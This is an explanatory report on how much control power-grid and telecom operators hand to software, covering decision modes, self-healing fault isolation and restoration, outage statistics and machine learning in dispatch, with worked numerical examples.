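# Autonomous control in power grids and telecom networks, and the decisions still reserved for people

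## Control decisions and what it means to reserve one for a person

Companies run electricity grids and telecommunications networks from control rooms, where staff watch measurements from thousands of devices and send back commands, such as opening a breaker, raising a generator's output or restarting a radio site. Software has done part of this work for decades and now does more of it. On some networks it locates a fault and disconnects the damaged section before anyone has read the alarm, while on others it only suggests an action. The decisions people still make, and why, vary between companies and sometimes between two switches on the same line.

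An electricity grid has two layers. The transmission network moves power between regions at high voltage. The distribution network delivers it at lower voltage along feeders, lines that each run from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. Each layer has its own control rooms. The telecom equivalent of a control room is the network operations centre.

### The rooms and the people in them

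Operators in a transmission control room keep the high-voltage network within its limits from minute to minute. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) reviewed control-room practice for a US government laboratory in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*. In their example of a mid-sized room, a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator work with a wallboard that shows the whole network. Their basic tool is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from field equipment every few seconds and carries commands back to it. Other programs run on top of SCADA, such as real-time contingency analysis, which calculates how the failure of a particular line or generator would affect the rest of the grid.

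The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for these control rooms in North America. There are about 180 transmission operators, and above them are 18 reliability coordinators, each of which monitors a whole region. A coordinator can refuse a request to take equipment out of service, and transmission operators must follow its directives. NERC's *SA for System Operators*, a guideline on situational awareness, lists the people who support the operators at the console, including trainers, IT staff, engineers and transmission planners.

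Most of the operators are not engineers. In the United States they tend to come from line and substation crews or from the reactor rooms of naval vessels. Anderson and colleagues report that they rely on experience, procedures and what other people tell them, and that they are sceptical of new tools. As of 2024, these control rooms had little automation. People performed most control actions and coordinated them by voice with field crews and other control centres.

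Distribution operators do similar work closer to the customer. According to the trade magazine Electric Energy Online, they respond to alarms, switch devices to isolate problems and re-route electricity, and work out where field crews need to go. Newcomers learn by sitting next to an experienced operator, often for several years. O*NET OnLine's *Power Distributors and Dispatchers*, an entry in a US occupational database, also lists clearances and switching orders. A clearance permits a crew to work on a line, so a mistake in the control room can kill someone in the field.

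A telecom network operations centre looks after radio masts, fibre routes and the computers that direct calls and data. First-line staff watch alarms and open a ticket for each fault, specialists take the cases the first line cannot resolve, and technicians replace hardware on site. Because most telecom equipment is computerised, staff can make many repairs remotely, such as by restarting a card, moving traffic to another route or restoring the previous day's configuration. Power faults more often involve physical damage, such as a fallen conductor.

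### How much time a decision allows

Protection is the fastest layer. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a breaker when the value crosses a setting. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) describes relays that disconnect pre-selected customers within fractions of a second, or within seconds, of frequency reaching a set value, which is too fast for a person to take part.

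All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America. When supply falls short of demand, they slow down together and the frequency falls. In the first seconds, the spinning mass of the machines releases energy, which slows the fall. Governors, the speed controllers on individual generators, then add output. A typical governor has a 5% "droop", meaning that it would call for the unit's full output if the frequency fell by 3 Hz, so a dip of 0.03 Hz adds about 1% of full output. This response stops the fall within about a minute but does not bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

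Automatic generation control does that, over roughly one to ten minutes. It is control-room software that works from a number called the area control error, which it recalculates at least every six seconds:

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}$$

The first bracket is the actual flow across the area's borders minus the scheduled flow, with power coming in counted as negative. The second is the actual frequency minus the scheduled frequency. *B* is the area's obligation to support frequency, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and the last term corrects for metering error. In an example from NERC, an area with a *B* of −50 is scheduled to import 300 MW, but 310 MW flow in, and the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. The area is generating 5 MW too little, even though the high frequency alone would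 indicate too much generation. Software calculates the error and sends raise and lower signals to the generators, and the dispatcher adds manual adjustments where they help.

People are most useful in control decisions that allow minutes to act. These include dispatch (deciding how much each generator, battery or flexible load should produce or consume in the next minutes) and most planned and corrective switching. Some limits on the North American grid protect against cascading outages, and when a flow exceeds one of them, operators have 15 minutes to bring it back within the limit. If less disruptive measures fail, they must use load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. To catch problems earlier, transmission operators have to reassess the state of the grid every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues found that in practice they do it every five, which leaves time to fix the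 model if it fails to solve.

An operator has limited time to relieve an overloaded line before a relay trips it. The flow then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip as well. Load shedding can likewise be manual or automatic. An operator can order it when there is a quarter of an hour to act, and under-frequency relays can do it without an order. Whether load shedding is a human decision therefore depends on how fast the system is failing.

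On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published an expert panel's finding that many factors had interacted, including gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. The trade outlet Digital Substation reported that the cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Control room staff can perhaps finish one phone call in 90 seconds, but over 16 hours they have time to deliberate about what to energise next.

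### Five steps and four modes

T&D World's *What Does an Energy Control Center Operator (ECCO) Do?* describes an emergency that shows the parts of a single decision. A city depends on two circuits. A station operator notices that a tower or transformer on circuit 1 is on fire and phones the control centre. The operator there has to disconnect that circuit alone, without blacking out the city. To do this, the control-centre operator has to diagnose the problem (which equipment is in danger, what the other circuit can carry), choose which breakers to open, and open them. The company set the goal of making the burning equipment safe and keeping the city supplied long before the emergency.

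Any control decision can be divided into five steps: noticing a condition, diagnosing it, choosing an action, carrying it out and setting the goal. Different parties can perform each step. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed four functions as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. This report adds goal-setting because so much of the automatic equipment in power grids runs on values that an engineer entered earlier. An older model by Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a single ten-level scale, where giving more to the machine meant leaving less to the person. Treating the steps separately allows a mixed arrangement, such as software finding a fault and a person choosing which switch to operate.

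Four modes follow from who does what.

| Step | Manual | Advisory | Approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Person, with instruments | Software | Software | Software |
| Diagnose | Person | Software; person can check | Software; person can check | Software |
| Choose | Person | Software proposes, person chooses | Software proposes, person accepts or refuses | Software |
| Execute | Person | Person | Software, once a person accepts | Software; people can intervene |
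| Set the goal | Person | Person | Person | Person |

"Execute" here includes remote control. An operator who clicks on a breaker in SCADA has executed the action, although a mechanism moves the contacts.

Most recent proposals for AI in transmission control rooms give it an advisory role. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that operates the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for operators, who make the decisions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes the same role for a language model, which is meant to save operators effort without reducing their authority. The figures operators see come from the calculation software behind the model, because language models are unreliable with numbers.

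Advisory and approval mode can look nearly identical on a screen. In advisory mode, however, the operator has to carry out the action, perhaps over a dozen switching steps, and may spot an error on the way, whereas in approval mode one click executes all the steps. If the software displays a notice that it will act in thirty seconds unless somebody stops it, it is in automatic mode, however prominent the stop button, because it doesn't need anyone's acceptance.

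A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in system operations uses a coarser division into active control, co-pilot and decision support. Active control corresponds roughly to automatic mode and decision support to advisory mode. "Co-pilot" is harder to place because it could equally describe a program that drafts a switching plan for a person to carry out or one that carries out the plan itself after a person clicks. Those two arrangements are worth distinguishing when asking what people still decide.

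A mode describes one decision, and a single control room usually uses several modes. For example, automatic generation control runs in automatic mode at one desk, while contingency analysis at the next flags a possible overload and leaves the remedy to the operator. The contingency analysis is somewhere between manual and advisory mode.

### Why a decision is still a person's

People still do some tasks only because the company has not bought the equipment to automate them. Where a switch has no motor and no communications link, a crew has to drive out to it and "turn the crank", a phrase that Anderson and colleagues record. Once the company buys that equipment, the task can disappear without any debate about whether it should.

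A rule may also require a person to make a decision. Fewer rules do this than it appears, because many name an organisation instead. NERC's standards, for example, assign duties to transmission operators and reliability coordinators, which are companies. How far a company may use software to carry out such a duty is a legal question rather than a control engineering one.

A decision may also stay with a person because the company has chosen approval or advisory mode, even though its software could act alone. Caution in the control room is one likely motive. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac, 2023) describes operations staff as traditionally hesitant to accept automation, even as utilities look for ways to reduce their mental load.

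Companies can specify precisely who makes a decision. *Transfer of System Control Responsibilities*, a safety procedure from the British distribution company SSEN, sets out four arrangements for high-voltage switching. In the first, the control engineer directs the work and issues instructions one at a time or in blocks. The other three pass control to a field engineer for an agreed switching schedule, an agreed section with a single source of supply, or part of a network with several sources, normally no more than one feeder. These arrangements determine which person is in charge, but they reserve a decision for a person rather than software only at switches that software could have operated.

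Finally, a decision can fall to a person through handback, because the software cannot make it. The automation returns control to the operator when it meets a case outside its limits, such as a lost communications link or readings that contradict each other.

Only the rule and the company's choice are reservations in the strict sense, because in both cases someone with the authority to do so has left a person a decision that software could make or carry out. Handback can also amount to a reservation if a company sets the limits far tighter than the software needs, so that awkward but solvable cases always reach an operator. All four situations feel much the same to the operator, but different things would end them: a purchase, a change in the law, a change of company policy, or better software. A count of "human decisions" that combines all four is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone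 trusts the automation.

### A relay, an OK button and a crank

An engineer works out that a relay should trip a line above a certain current and enters the setting. Months later, the relay trips the line. This is automatic mode: the engineer set the goal and the rule, and the relay did the rest, so the trip is not a reserved decision. A person did choose the settings, but based on information about the network that can go out of date. The relay manufacturer SEL warns of this in a technical paper on distribution networks under wide-area automatic control. Engineers coordinate protection devices to suit the normal layout of the lines. That coordination may fail after the controller reroutes the supply, so the controller needs to be able to switch the devices to another group of settings. An engineer may still write each group, but software picks which one applies.

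An operator who presses OK on every proposal is formally working in approval mode. The decision is reserved, since nothing happens without the press and the operator could refuse. But if the operator never refuses, the software has in effect made the choice, and removing the button would change little except the delay. There is some reason to expect operators to approve proposals this way. Anderson and colleagues describe experienced operators as considering one option at a time: they recognise a familiar pattern, think of an action, test it in their head or in a simulator, and look for another only if the first seems inadequate. A ready-made proposal could easily take the place of that first idea. The definitions establish who has the authority to decide, but judging whether that person exercises it requires evidence about operators who approve by habit.

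A switch that can only be turned by hand does not necessarily leave the decision to a person. If a control engineer selects the switch and a crew turns it, the work is entirely manual, though no decision is reserved. If software selects the switch and texts the crew, the arrangement is advisory mode as long as a control engineer may overrule the message. If everyone has to comply, it fits none of the four modes, because the software makes the choice and a person only carries it out. Fitting a motor would not necessarily reduce human control. The company could set the motor to run only after a person presses an approval button, and the switch would then have a reserved decision for the first time.

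## Fault isolation in self-healing distribution grids

When a tree brings down a wire, the substation breaker may open and cut off every customer on the feeder, although most of them live along undamaged stretches of line. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) uses software, sensors and remote-controlled switches to disconnect the damaged stretch and restore power to as many of the other customers as it can. Utilities often call a feeder with FLISR "self-healing", but the equipment only routes power around the damage, and a crew still has to repair the line. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) traces the technology to the 1990s. It grew out of simpler schemes using reclosers, which are breakers mounted along the line that open on a fault and close again automatically.

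Routing power around damage requires a second source. Feeders normally run as separate branches, but many end close to a neighbouring feeder, and a normally open tie switch can connect the two. On a feeder with no tie, FLISR can restore power only to customers between the substation and the fault.

### From the trip to the tie switch

In a simple example, a feeder has four sections in a row, numbered outward from the substation. Each section has 500 customers and 2 MW of load, and remote-controlled switches separate the sections. At the far end of section 4, a tie switch leads to a neighbouring feeder with 3.5 MW of spare capacity. A fault occurs in section 2, and the repair will take 120 minutes.

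The protection system acts first by opening the substation breaker, which cuts power to all 2,000 customers. Many faults clear by themselves, such as when a branch touches the wire and falls away, so the breaker closes again to test the line. *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems*, by the protection engineer Apostolov, gives two to four reclosing attempts as typical. If the fault persists, the breaker locks out, meaning that it stays open until it receives a command to close. FLISR normally starts only after this lockout. Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021), the process manual for a network-management system used by utilities, treats a breaker opening and immediately reclosing as a momentary outage, for which the restoration logic takes no action.

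After a lockout, the software requests readings from the devices along the feeder. Fault indicators at the switches register whether a fault current has passed. On a line fed from one end, that current flows from the substation to the fault and no further, so the fault must lie between the last device that registered the current and the first that did not. In the example, the indicators at the breaker and at the switch between sections 1 and 2 registered it, while the one between sections 2 and 3 did not. The fault is therefore in section 2, and the software opens the switches at both ends of that section.

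The software then checks the spare capacity. Since the dead sections draw no current, it uses the loads measured just before the trip. The substation breaker can close and supply section 1 as before. Sections 3 and 4 together need 4 MW, which is more than the 3.5 MW the neighbouring feeder can spare. The software therefore opens the switch between them, closes the tie and restores section 4 alone. The remaining 1.5 MW is too little for section 3, so its 500 customers have to wait for the repair even though nothing is wrong with their line.

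A real network may have several suitable ties. Oracle's software runs a power-flow calculation to work out the currents and voltages each option would produce, and rejects or flags any option that would exceed a limit. It gives priority to a tie that has enough capacity, draws on the same substation and leads to a feeder without its own generators. If several qualify, it selects the one that would leave the most capacity unused. Utilities can adjust the ranking weights, for example to favour critical customers or plans with fewer switching steps. When no single tie is sufficient, the software can also move some of the neighbouring feeder's load to a third feeder. In the example, moving only 0.5 MW would be enough to restore section 3 as well.

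Finally, the software sends the switching commands through SCADA and waits for each device to confirm. If a step still fails after the permitted retries, the software skips the remaining steps in that block, because otherwise a tie switch might close while the fault is still connected.

By default, Oracle allows 10 seconds for the fresh readings and up to 15 seconds to find a solution, so switching starts about 25 seconds after the lockout. If the calculation takes longer than 15 seconds, the software does not execute the plan itself, and an operator has to start it.

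### Central, substation and peer-to-peer designs

The sequence above describes a central design, in which one server holds a model of the whole network. The server can compare every available route and account for local generation, so it suits feeders with many ties. According to Apostolov, restoration takes from 10 seconds to a minute or more, because readings have to travel to the control centre and commands back. A storm that damages power lines may also damage the communication links, and a server failure would stop automatic restoration everywhere.

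Some utilities run the logic in the substation instead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes how Pepco Holdings, a group of utilities around Washington, DC, did this with hardened computers. When a breaker or recloser opened, the local computer processed field data received by radio and sent switching commands, usually finishing in less than a minute. If it needed another substation's feeder, it communicated with the computer there. Running the logic locally shortens the communication path, but a plan involving several substations still depends on the links between them.

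In a peer-to-peer design, the switches coordinate restoration among themselves. The *IntelliTeam® SG Automatic Restoration System Dispatcher's Guide*, from the US switchgear manufacturer S&C Electric, describes a system that divides a feeder into "teams", each a stretch of line together with the devices at its ends. A software agent called a coach gathers readings from its team's devices and exchanges them with neighbouring coaches. If one tie can carry the whole affected stretch, the system closes that tie. If not, it opens all the switches between the fault and the tie, then closes them one at a time, checking capacity before each. On the example feeder, it would restore section 4 and leave the switch to section 3 open because only 1.5 MW would be left. It would then keep checking for spare capacity until a timer expired.

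This design can be very fast. Chattanooga's municipal utility, EPB, installed about 1,200 automated switches on 171 circuits, and *Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study* (Glass, Melin and colleagues, 2015) reports that they routinely completed switching in one to two seconds. EPB also had a fibre-optic network connecting its equipment, which many utilities lack. Apostolov gives restoration times below 200 milliseconds for devices that exchange high-priority messages of a kind developed for protection relays. But these systems need reliable links and careful configuration, and they lack the central server's view of loading across the whole network.

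Reclosers can restore supply even without communication, each using timers and its own voltage and current readings. If voltage is lost for long enough, the tie recloser closes and briefly feeds the fault from the other side, until the recloser next to the fault trips. Apostolov considers this well suited to simple rural loops, where it works even if every radio link has failed. But the devices cannot check how heavily the neighbouring feeder is loaded. On the example feeder, the tie recloser would close and try to supply sections 3 and 4 together, exceeding the spare capacity by 0.5 MW, unless an engineer had ruled this out in the settings.

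Hybrid designs give field devices enough logic to act on their own and let a central system refine the result when communication links are working. Apostolov cites Irish trials in which local logic ran in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 1,000 milliseconds or more for a central system over a mobile network. Full restoration takes much longer because it also includes the breaker's attempts to reclose and the time the switches take to move.

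### Fixed rules and learned models

The switching logic that Oracle and S&C document consists of fixed rules and electrical calculations, so an engineer can trace why a tie switch closed. Oracle's software also saves the network's pre-fault state so that users can review the case later. The rules still have to fit the local network. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Southern Company, which owns utilities in the south-eastern United States, needed 20 feeder templates, while its vendors had initially offered two or three.

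Researchers are testing machine learning for choosing which switches to use when restoring power. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) built a benchmark of 800 simulated cases that begin after the fault has been isolated. Language-model agents could gather evidence, evaluate switches and carry out restoration steps within fixed operating limits, sometimes with incomplete or conflicting information. Five models completed 78,750 episodes in total. The researchers scored each episode by its regret, the scaled shortfall from the best available result. Every model had a median regret of zero, so at least half of its restorations matched the best available result. But in the worst 5% of episodes, regret was at least 0.81 for every model.

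A utility cares more about that 5% than about the median. A rule-based program that cannot find a valid plan can stop and alert an operator, while a language model may carry on with a poor plan that looks reasonable. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary conclude that such agents need external safety checks. That could mean letting the power-flow calculation and the blocking rules determine what the model may execute.

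Machine learning could also help decide where repair crews go. In *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026) trained a program by trial and error to assign crews as field reports came in. In tests limited to simulated hurricanes and floods, it reduced unsupplied energy, the time to restore critical loads and travel distance compared with conventional optimisation and simple rules. The program decides which damage a crew repairs next, normally a dispatcher's job, but does not operate switches.

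### One minute or seven

Two common measures show how waiting for an operator's approval affects customers. The number of customers interrupted includes only those with sustained interruptions, which last five minutes or longer in the US figures used here. Customer-minutes are the time each customer spends without power, added up over all customers.

Suppose automatic switching restores sections 1 and 4 of the example feeder in one minute, but takes seven minutes if it needs approval.

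| | Automatic, 1 minute | Approval, 7 minutes | No switching before repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer-minutes, sections 1 and 4 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 120,000 |
| Customer-minutes, sections 2 and 3 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Total customer-minutes | 121,000 | 127,000 | 240,000 |
| Sustained interruptions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Waiting for approval doubles the number of sustained interruptions but adds only about 5% to the customer-minutes. Customers in sections 2 and 3 account for most of the lost time, since they wait two hours in either case. The number of sustained interruptions doubles because the wait for approval exceeds the five-minute threshold. If an operator approved the plan after four minutes, there would be 1,000 sustained interruptions, the same as with the automatic system, and 124,000 customer-minutes.

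The U.S. Department of Energy found a similar but less extreme pattern in 266 FLISR operations that five utilities recorded between April 2013 and March 2014. The number of customers interrupted fell by 55% with fully automatic switching and by 35% when operators validated the plan. Customer-minutes of interruption fell by 53% with automatic switching and 47% with validation. Automatic operations typically took less than a minute and validated ones could take five minutes or more, so validation often pushed outages past the threshold without making the average outage much longer.

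These reductions come from comparing actual outages with the utilities' estimates of what would have happened without FLISR, not from a controlled trial. The two groups also involved different companies, with CenterPoint Energy in Houston requiring validation and Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company running fully automatic systems. The outages seem to have differed too. Dividing the estimated customer-minutes by the estimated number of customers gives an average outage without FLISR of about 65 minutes in the validated group and 89 minutes in the automatic group. Some of the gap between 55% and 35% may therefore be due to differences in the feeders, faults or estimates rather than to the approval step.

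The Department's totals are also inconsistent. According to its summary, FLISR reduced the number of interrupted customers by about 270,000 and customer-minutes of interruption by 38 million, but the tables behind the percentages add up to only about 208,000 and 18 million. The summary may include operations for which the utilities supplied less detail. Two other tables, which compare whole-feeder and partial-feeder outages, have the column headings for customers and customer-minutes swapped. With the headings corrected, they show that FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 37% in whole-feeder outages and 55% in partial-feeder outages, and customer-minutes by about half in both.

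NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility with about 1.1 million customers, moved from manual to automatic restoration in three modes:

- In Mode 1, operators worked out the switching sequence and controlled it themselves.
- In Mode 2, a computer simulation produced the sequence, and an operator had to validate it before any command went out.
- In Mode 3, the software executed the sequence without validation.

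These correspond to the manual, approval and automatic modes defined earlier. NSTAR tested all 166 of its automatic restoration loops in Mode 2, where operators could compare the software's plans with their own judgement and refuse them, then moved the loops to Mode 3 in 2013. CenterPoint still wanted more experience with its devices before making that move.

Financial incentives also favour automation. In many US states, regulators tie part of a utility's income to its reliability figures, so restoring power to a large group of customers after four minutes instead of seven can increase the company's income, even though the customers gain only three minutes. This gives utilities a reason to remove the approval step, or at least speed it up, whether or not operators make better decisions than the software.

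Glass and colleagues found that the average customer in Chattanooga had 1.42 interruptions a year before automation and 0.69 afterwards, and that yearly time without power fell from 112 minutes to about 62. But the average interruption lengthened from 79 to 89 minutes, because automation had removed many of the shorter ones from the count. These figures exclude major storms. They also compare different years, so other changes on the network could have contributed.

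Newer results are mostly utility or vendor estimates. T&D World cites a federally sponsored study which estimated that the FLISR system of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, avoided 391 million customer-minutes of outage. The study valued them at $828.8 million, against a cost of $194 million. Alabama Power estimates that its system has spared more than a million customers a sustained outage. GE Vernova's *What is Self-Healing Grid Technology?* reports 32 successful automatic restorations in one year at an unnamed North American customer, with an average restoration time of three minutes. Unlike the 2014 study, none of these sources gives separate results for automatic switching and switching that requires approval. Brian Deaver of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) told T&D World that no standard performance tests for FLISR exist, which makes systems hard to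 compare.

### What utilities still leave to people

Even in automatic mode, a system returns some cases to an operator. In Oracle's software, the plan usually drops to manual mode (approval mode in this report). The operator sees the proposed plan and can change it or choose another, then execute it all at once or step by step.

Overloads are one reason. In the example, an operator might decide to supply section 3 as well, putting 4 MW on a tie with 3.5 MW to spare, perhaps because the section contains a hospital and the equipment can tolerate a small overload for two hours. According to Oracle's *FLISR Automatic Mode with Violations*, the user has to apply an override, confirm it and then start the switching plan. If the plan has independent parts, the software executes those without violations and leaves the rest to the user. It can also proceed when an overload existed before the fault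 and the plan would not make it worse. Both Oracle and S&C have settings that can permit automatic transfers despite an overload, so this is a reserved decision in the strict sense.

Local generation makes overloads harder to predict. Suppose the customers in section 4 were really using 4 MW, half of it from their own solar panels, so the feeder had to supply only 2 MW. Under the US connection standard, the panels must disconnect during an outage, and they may take seconds to minutes to reconnect once power returns. *Considerations for Automatic Outage Restoration in Distribution Systems With Distributed Energy Resources* warns that this delay can cause overloads and low voltage. When the tie closed, it would at first have to carry 4 MW rather than the 2 MW measured before the fault.

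Ambiguous fault locations are another reason. An electrical measurement may indicate how far away a fault is, but on a feeder with many side branches, several places can match the same reading, according to T&D World. Oracle's software can abort if the fault indicators contradict each other, and it stops if it detects several faults on the same feeder. If voltage readings are missing, it either stops or leaves the plan for an operator to review. People then have to locate the fault using customers' reports, smart meter data and line inspections by crews. Where utilities rely mainly on manual methods, T&D World estimates that finding the fault takes 20–30% of the outage, or perhaps 45 to 60 minutes.

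A line needs a stricter rule while people are working on it, because a tie switch that closed automatically could electrocute someone. Utilities can configure Oracle's software to exclude any device that has a crew on site or a certain type of safety tag. On S&C Electric's equipment, a hot-line tag marks a device that must not close automatically while people work on an energised line. The tag also disables restoration in every team that includes the device. If someone operates a switch by hand, its teams stop restoring automatically until the resulting alarm clears. By default a person must clear the alarm, but the utility can set a timer to clear it once the switch is back in its normal position.

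After the repair, someone has to decide whether the line is safe to re-energise. S&C's system requires a person to close the first switch upstream of the repaired section, either on site or through SCADA. If the utility has enabled automatic return, the remaining switches then go back to their normal positions without further commands. Otherwise staff restore them one team at a time, working outward from the repair. The switches can measure voltage and current, but those readings don't show whether the crew has removed its grounding cables and left.

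A PG&E procedure instructs distribution operators to disable FLISR in advance on circuits that feed areas designated as high-risk for wildfire. A broken conductor lying in dry grass may spark again each time a recloser tests the line, so the procedure also requires the company to list the devices whose reclosing must be off before the fire season starts. PG&E also disables FLISR on every circuit where it has switched on fast-trip settings, which disconnect a faulty line sooner (PG&E, 2022). Neighbouring circuits without those settings keep FLISR. If a device has no working remote connection, staff must go there immediately to disable reclosing by hand.

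Unlike a preventive wildfire shutoff, these measures keep the line in service until it trips, then make people responsible for what happens next. In PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS)* (2024), a dispatcher first checks whether an outage on a fast-trip circuit was planned, then verifies it with the distribution operator and records whether a field worker needs to go out. As a result, customers who might have had power back within a minute wait longer, a delay PG&E accepts in exchange for a lower risk of fire.

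Suppressing the reclosing function on a breaker or recloser also disables FLISR on that device without a separate command, according to Oracle's *Viewing FLISR Disabled Devices*. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* describes a signal that switches off automatic restoration across the system during load shedding. Without this signal, the software might mistake deliberate disconnections for a fault and reconnect those customers. Operators cannot return the system to automatic or manual mode until the signal ends.

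Some utilities switch off FLISR during storms because their staff do not trust it. *Enhancing Grid Resilience With FLISR*, from the engineering consultancy Burns & McDonnell, warns that operations teams may want more control over switching and disable the system in storms or even on ordinary days. They have some reason for caution, because a storm can cause several faults on one feeder and damage communication links, leaving the software with incomplete readings. But storms are also when automation could save the most work. EPRI has identified keeping such functions working during storms as an area for research.

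A storm in Chattanooga on 5 July 2012 affected 56 feeders when EPB had 10 switching crews available. Sustained outages hit 32,043 customers, and Glass and colleagues estimate that the number would have been 72,622 without automation. They credit automation with all restorations that took less than five minutes. But on some circuits the automatic system had not acted, and a dispatcher noticed the problem, reviewed the options and restored power remotely, generally in two to three minutes.

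## Machine learning in dispatch and the instructions engineers still send

Power grid dispatch sets new output targets every few minutes, all day. Computers have calculated the cheapest targets for decades, but people still choose some of the inputs. In Great Britain, engineers also decide which of the resulting instructions to send.

### The cheapest mix of power plants

Engineers write dispatch as an optimisation problem. They look for the output *p* of each plant that minimises total cost while meeting demand and respecting the limits of the lines and the plants:

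$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i c_i\,p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = D, \qquad |f_\ell(p)| \le F_\ell, \qquad p_i^{\min} \le p_i \le p_i^{\max}$$

Here *c* is the cost of a megawatt-hour from each plant and *D* is demand. The flow *f* on each line depends on the plants' outputs and must not exceed the line's limit *F*. The last condition keeps each plant's output within its range. This version leaves out electrical losses and the time plants need to change their output.

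Suppose plant A generates at $20 per MWh and plant B at $50. Each can produce up to 300 MW, and demand is 350 MW, but A's power has to travel over a line that can carry only 200 MW. The cheapest solution is to fill the line from A and take the remaining 150 MW from B, which costs 200 × 20 + 150 × 50 = $11,500 an hour. If the line could carry everything A can produce, the cost would be $8,500 an hour.

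Suppose an engineer is worried about the line and lowers its limit to 180 MW. The software then cuts plant A to 180 MW and raises plant B to 170 MW, the cheapest outputs the new limit allows. The cost rises by $600 to $12,100 an hour, because each megawatt taken off the limit costs $30 an hour, the difference between the two plants' prices. The engineer's decision caused the whole increase, although the engineer did not choose either plant's output. The extra cost may be worth paying if a storm is approaching the line.

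### Where machine learning fits in

The most established use of machine learning in dispatch is forecasting *D*. If a model forecasts 340 MW instead of 350, the optimiser will find the cheapest way to supply 340 MW, which is 10 MW too little. Forecasting models can also set some of the limits on the optimiser's choices, as the engineer does with the line limit. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Great Britain's grid, uses machine learning to decide how much reserve to hold, which is spare capacity to cover sudden losses and forecast errors. According to NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026), the models use demand, wind and system conditions, and replace fixed settings that held more reserve than necessary. NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025) put the expected saving at £29 million a year.

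Machine learning can also give the optimiser a warm start. A model trained on earlier cases predicts the answer, or which limits will matter, and the solver starts its search from that prediction. In the two-plant example, knowing that A's line will be full is almost enough to solve the problem. Because the solver still enforces every constraint, a poor prediction wastes time but doesn't overload a line.

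A more ambitious method replaces the solver with a neural network. The full dispatch problem, known as optimal power flow, includes voltages and the equations of alternating current, which make it slow to solve for a large grid. Researchers can solve thousands of cases in advance and use them to train the neural network to predict plant outputs from demand. The trained model then produces an answer in one pass.

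Such a model has to be judged on its speed, its cost gap (how much more its answer costs than the best one) and its constraint violations together. If a model proposed 206 MW from plant A and 144 MW from plant B, the cost would be $11,320 an hour, which is $180 less than the true optimum, but the line would carry 6 MW too much. A model trained only with a limit of 200 MW, and which does not take the limit as an input, would keep proposing 200 MW after the engineer had lowered the limit to 180, putting 20 MW too much on the line.

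Repair methods move an infeasible answer back inside the limits. Here, that means shifting 6 MW from A to B. On a real network, such a shift changes the flow on many lines, so the repair may require solving another optimisation problem. That uses up some of the time saved.

Certification provides a guarantee about an answer without requiring trust in the model that produced it. Checking the constraints shows whether the answer is feasible, and a lower bound on the cost shows how far from the optimum it could be. In the example, B must supply whatever A does not, so the cost in dollars is 17,500 − 30*p*, where *p* is A's output in MW. Since *p* cannot exceed 200, no feasible answer costs less than $11,500. A cautious model that proposed 190 MW from A and 160 MW from B would cost $11,800, which the bound shows is at most 2.6% above the optimum.

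Researchers usually test machine-learning methods for optimal power flow on published model grids, where they know the layout and the rating of every line. On a live grid, lines go out of service for repairs, operators change the layout by switching, and engineers revise limits during a shift. Good average results on a model grid are therefore weak evidence that a method will work well when two lines are out.

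NESO's figures for its live optimisers indicate what a learned method would have to improve on. The company describes its national dispatch problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, a conventional form of optimisation in which some choices are all-or-nothing. Loukarakis and Melchor (2025), in *Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group*, analysed a month of runs by two faster programs that select individual units. The program with a 10-second limit reached the lowest possible cost in time in about 90% of cases for batteries and 80% for small generating units. The program with a 60-second limit, which looks further ahead, did so in about 80% and 50% of cases, respectively. A warm start might help with the remaining cases, but NESO was exploring the simpler remedy of solving the problem in five-minute steps instead of one-minute steps and filling in the detail afterwards.

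### Automatic targets and British instructions

In Texas, ERCOT's market software solves the dispatch problem about every five minutes and electronically sends each plant a new target without anyone approving each one. Australia's main electricity market also sends out targets automatically every five minutes. Operators in both places can adjust a limit or order a plant to do something else, but this report classifies both systems as running in automatic mode because the next set of targets goes out even if operators do nothing.

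Great Britain uses self-dispatch, in which generators trade their power and plan their own output. NESO then uses a market called the Balancing Mechanism to correct any mismatch between supply and demand and any overloading of the network. Companies submit offers to increase output and bids to reduce it, each with a price. NESO's engineers accept the ones they need, and each acceptance is an instruction to the plant or battery.

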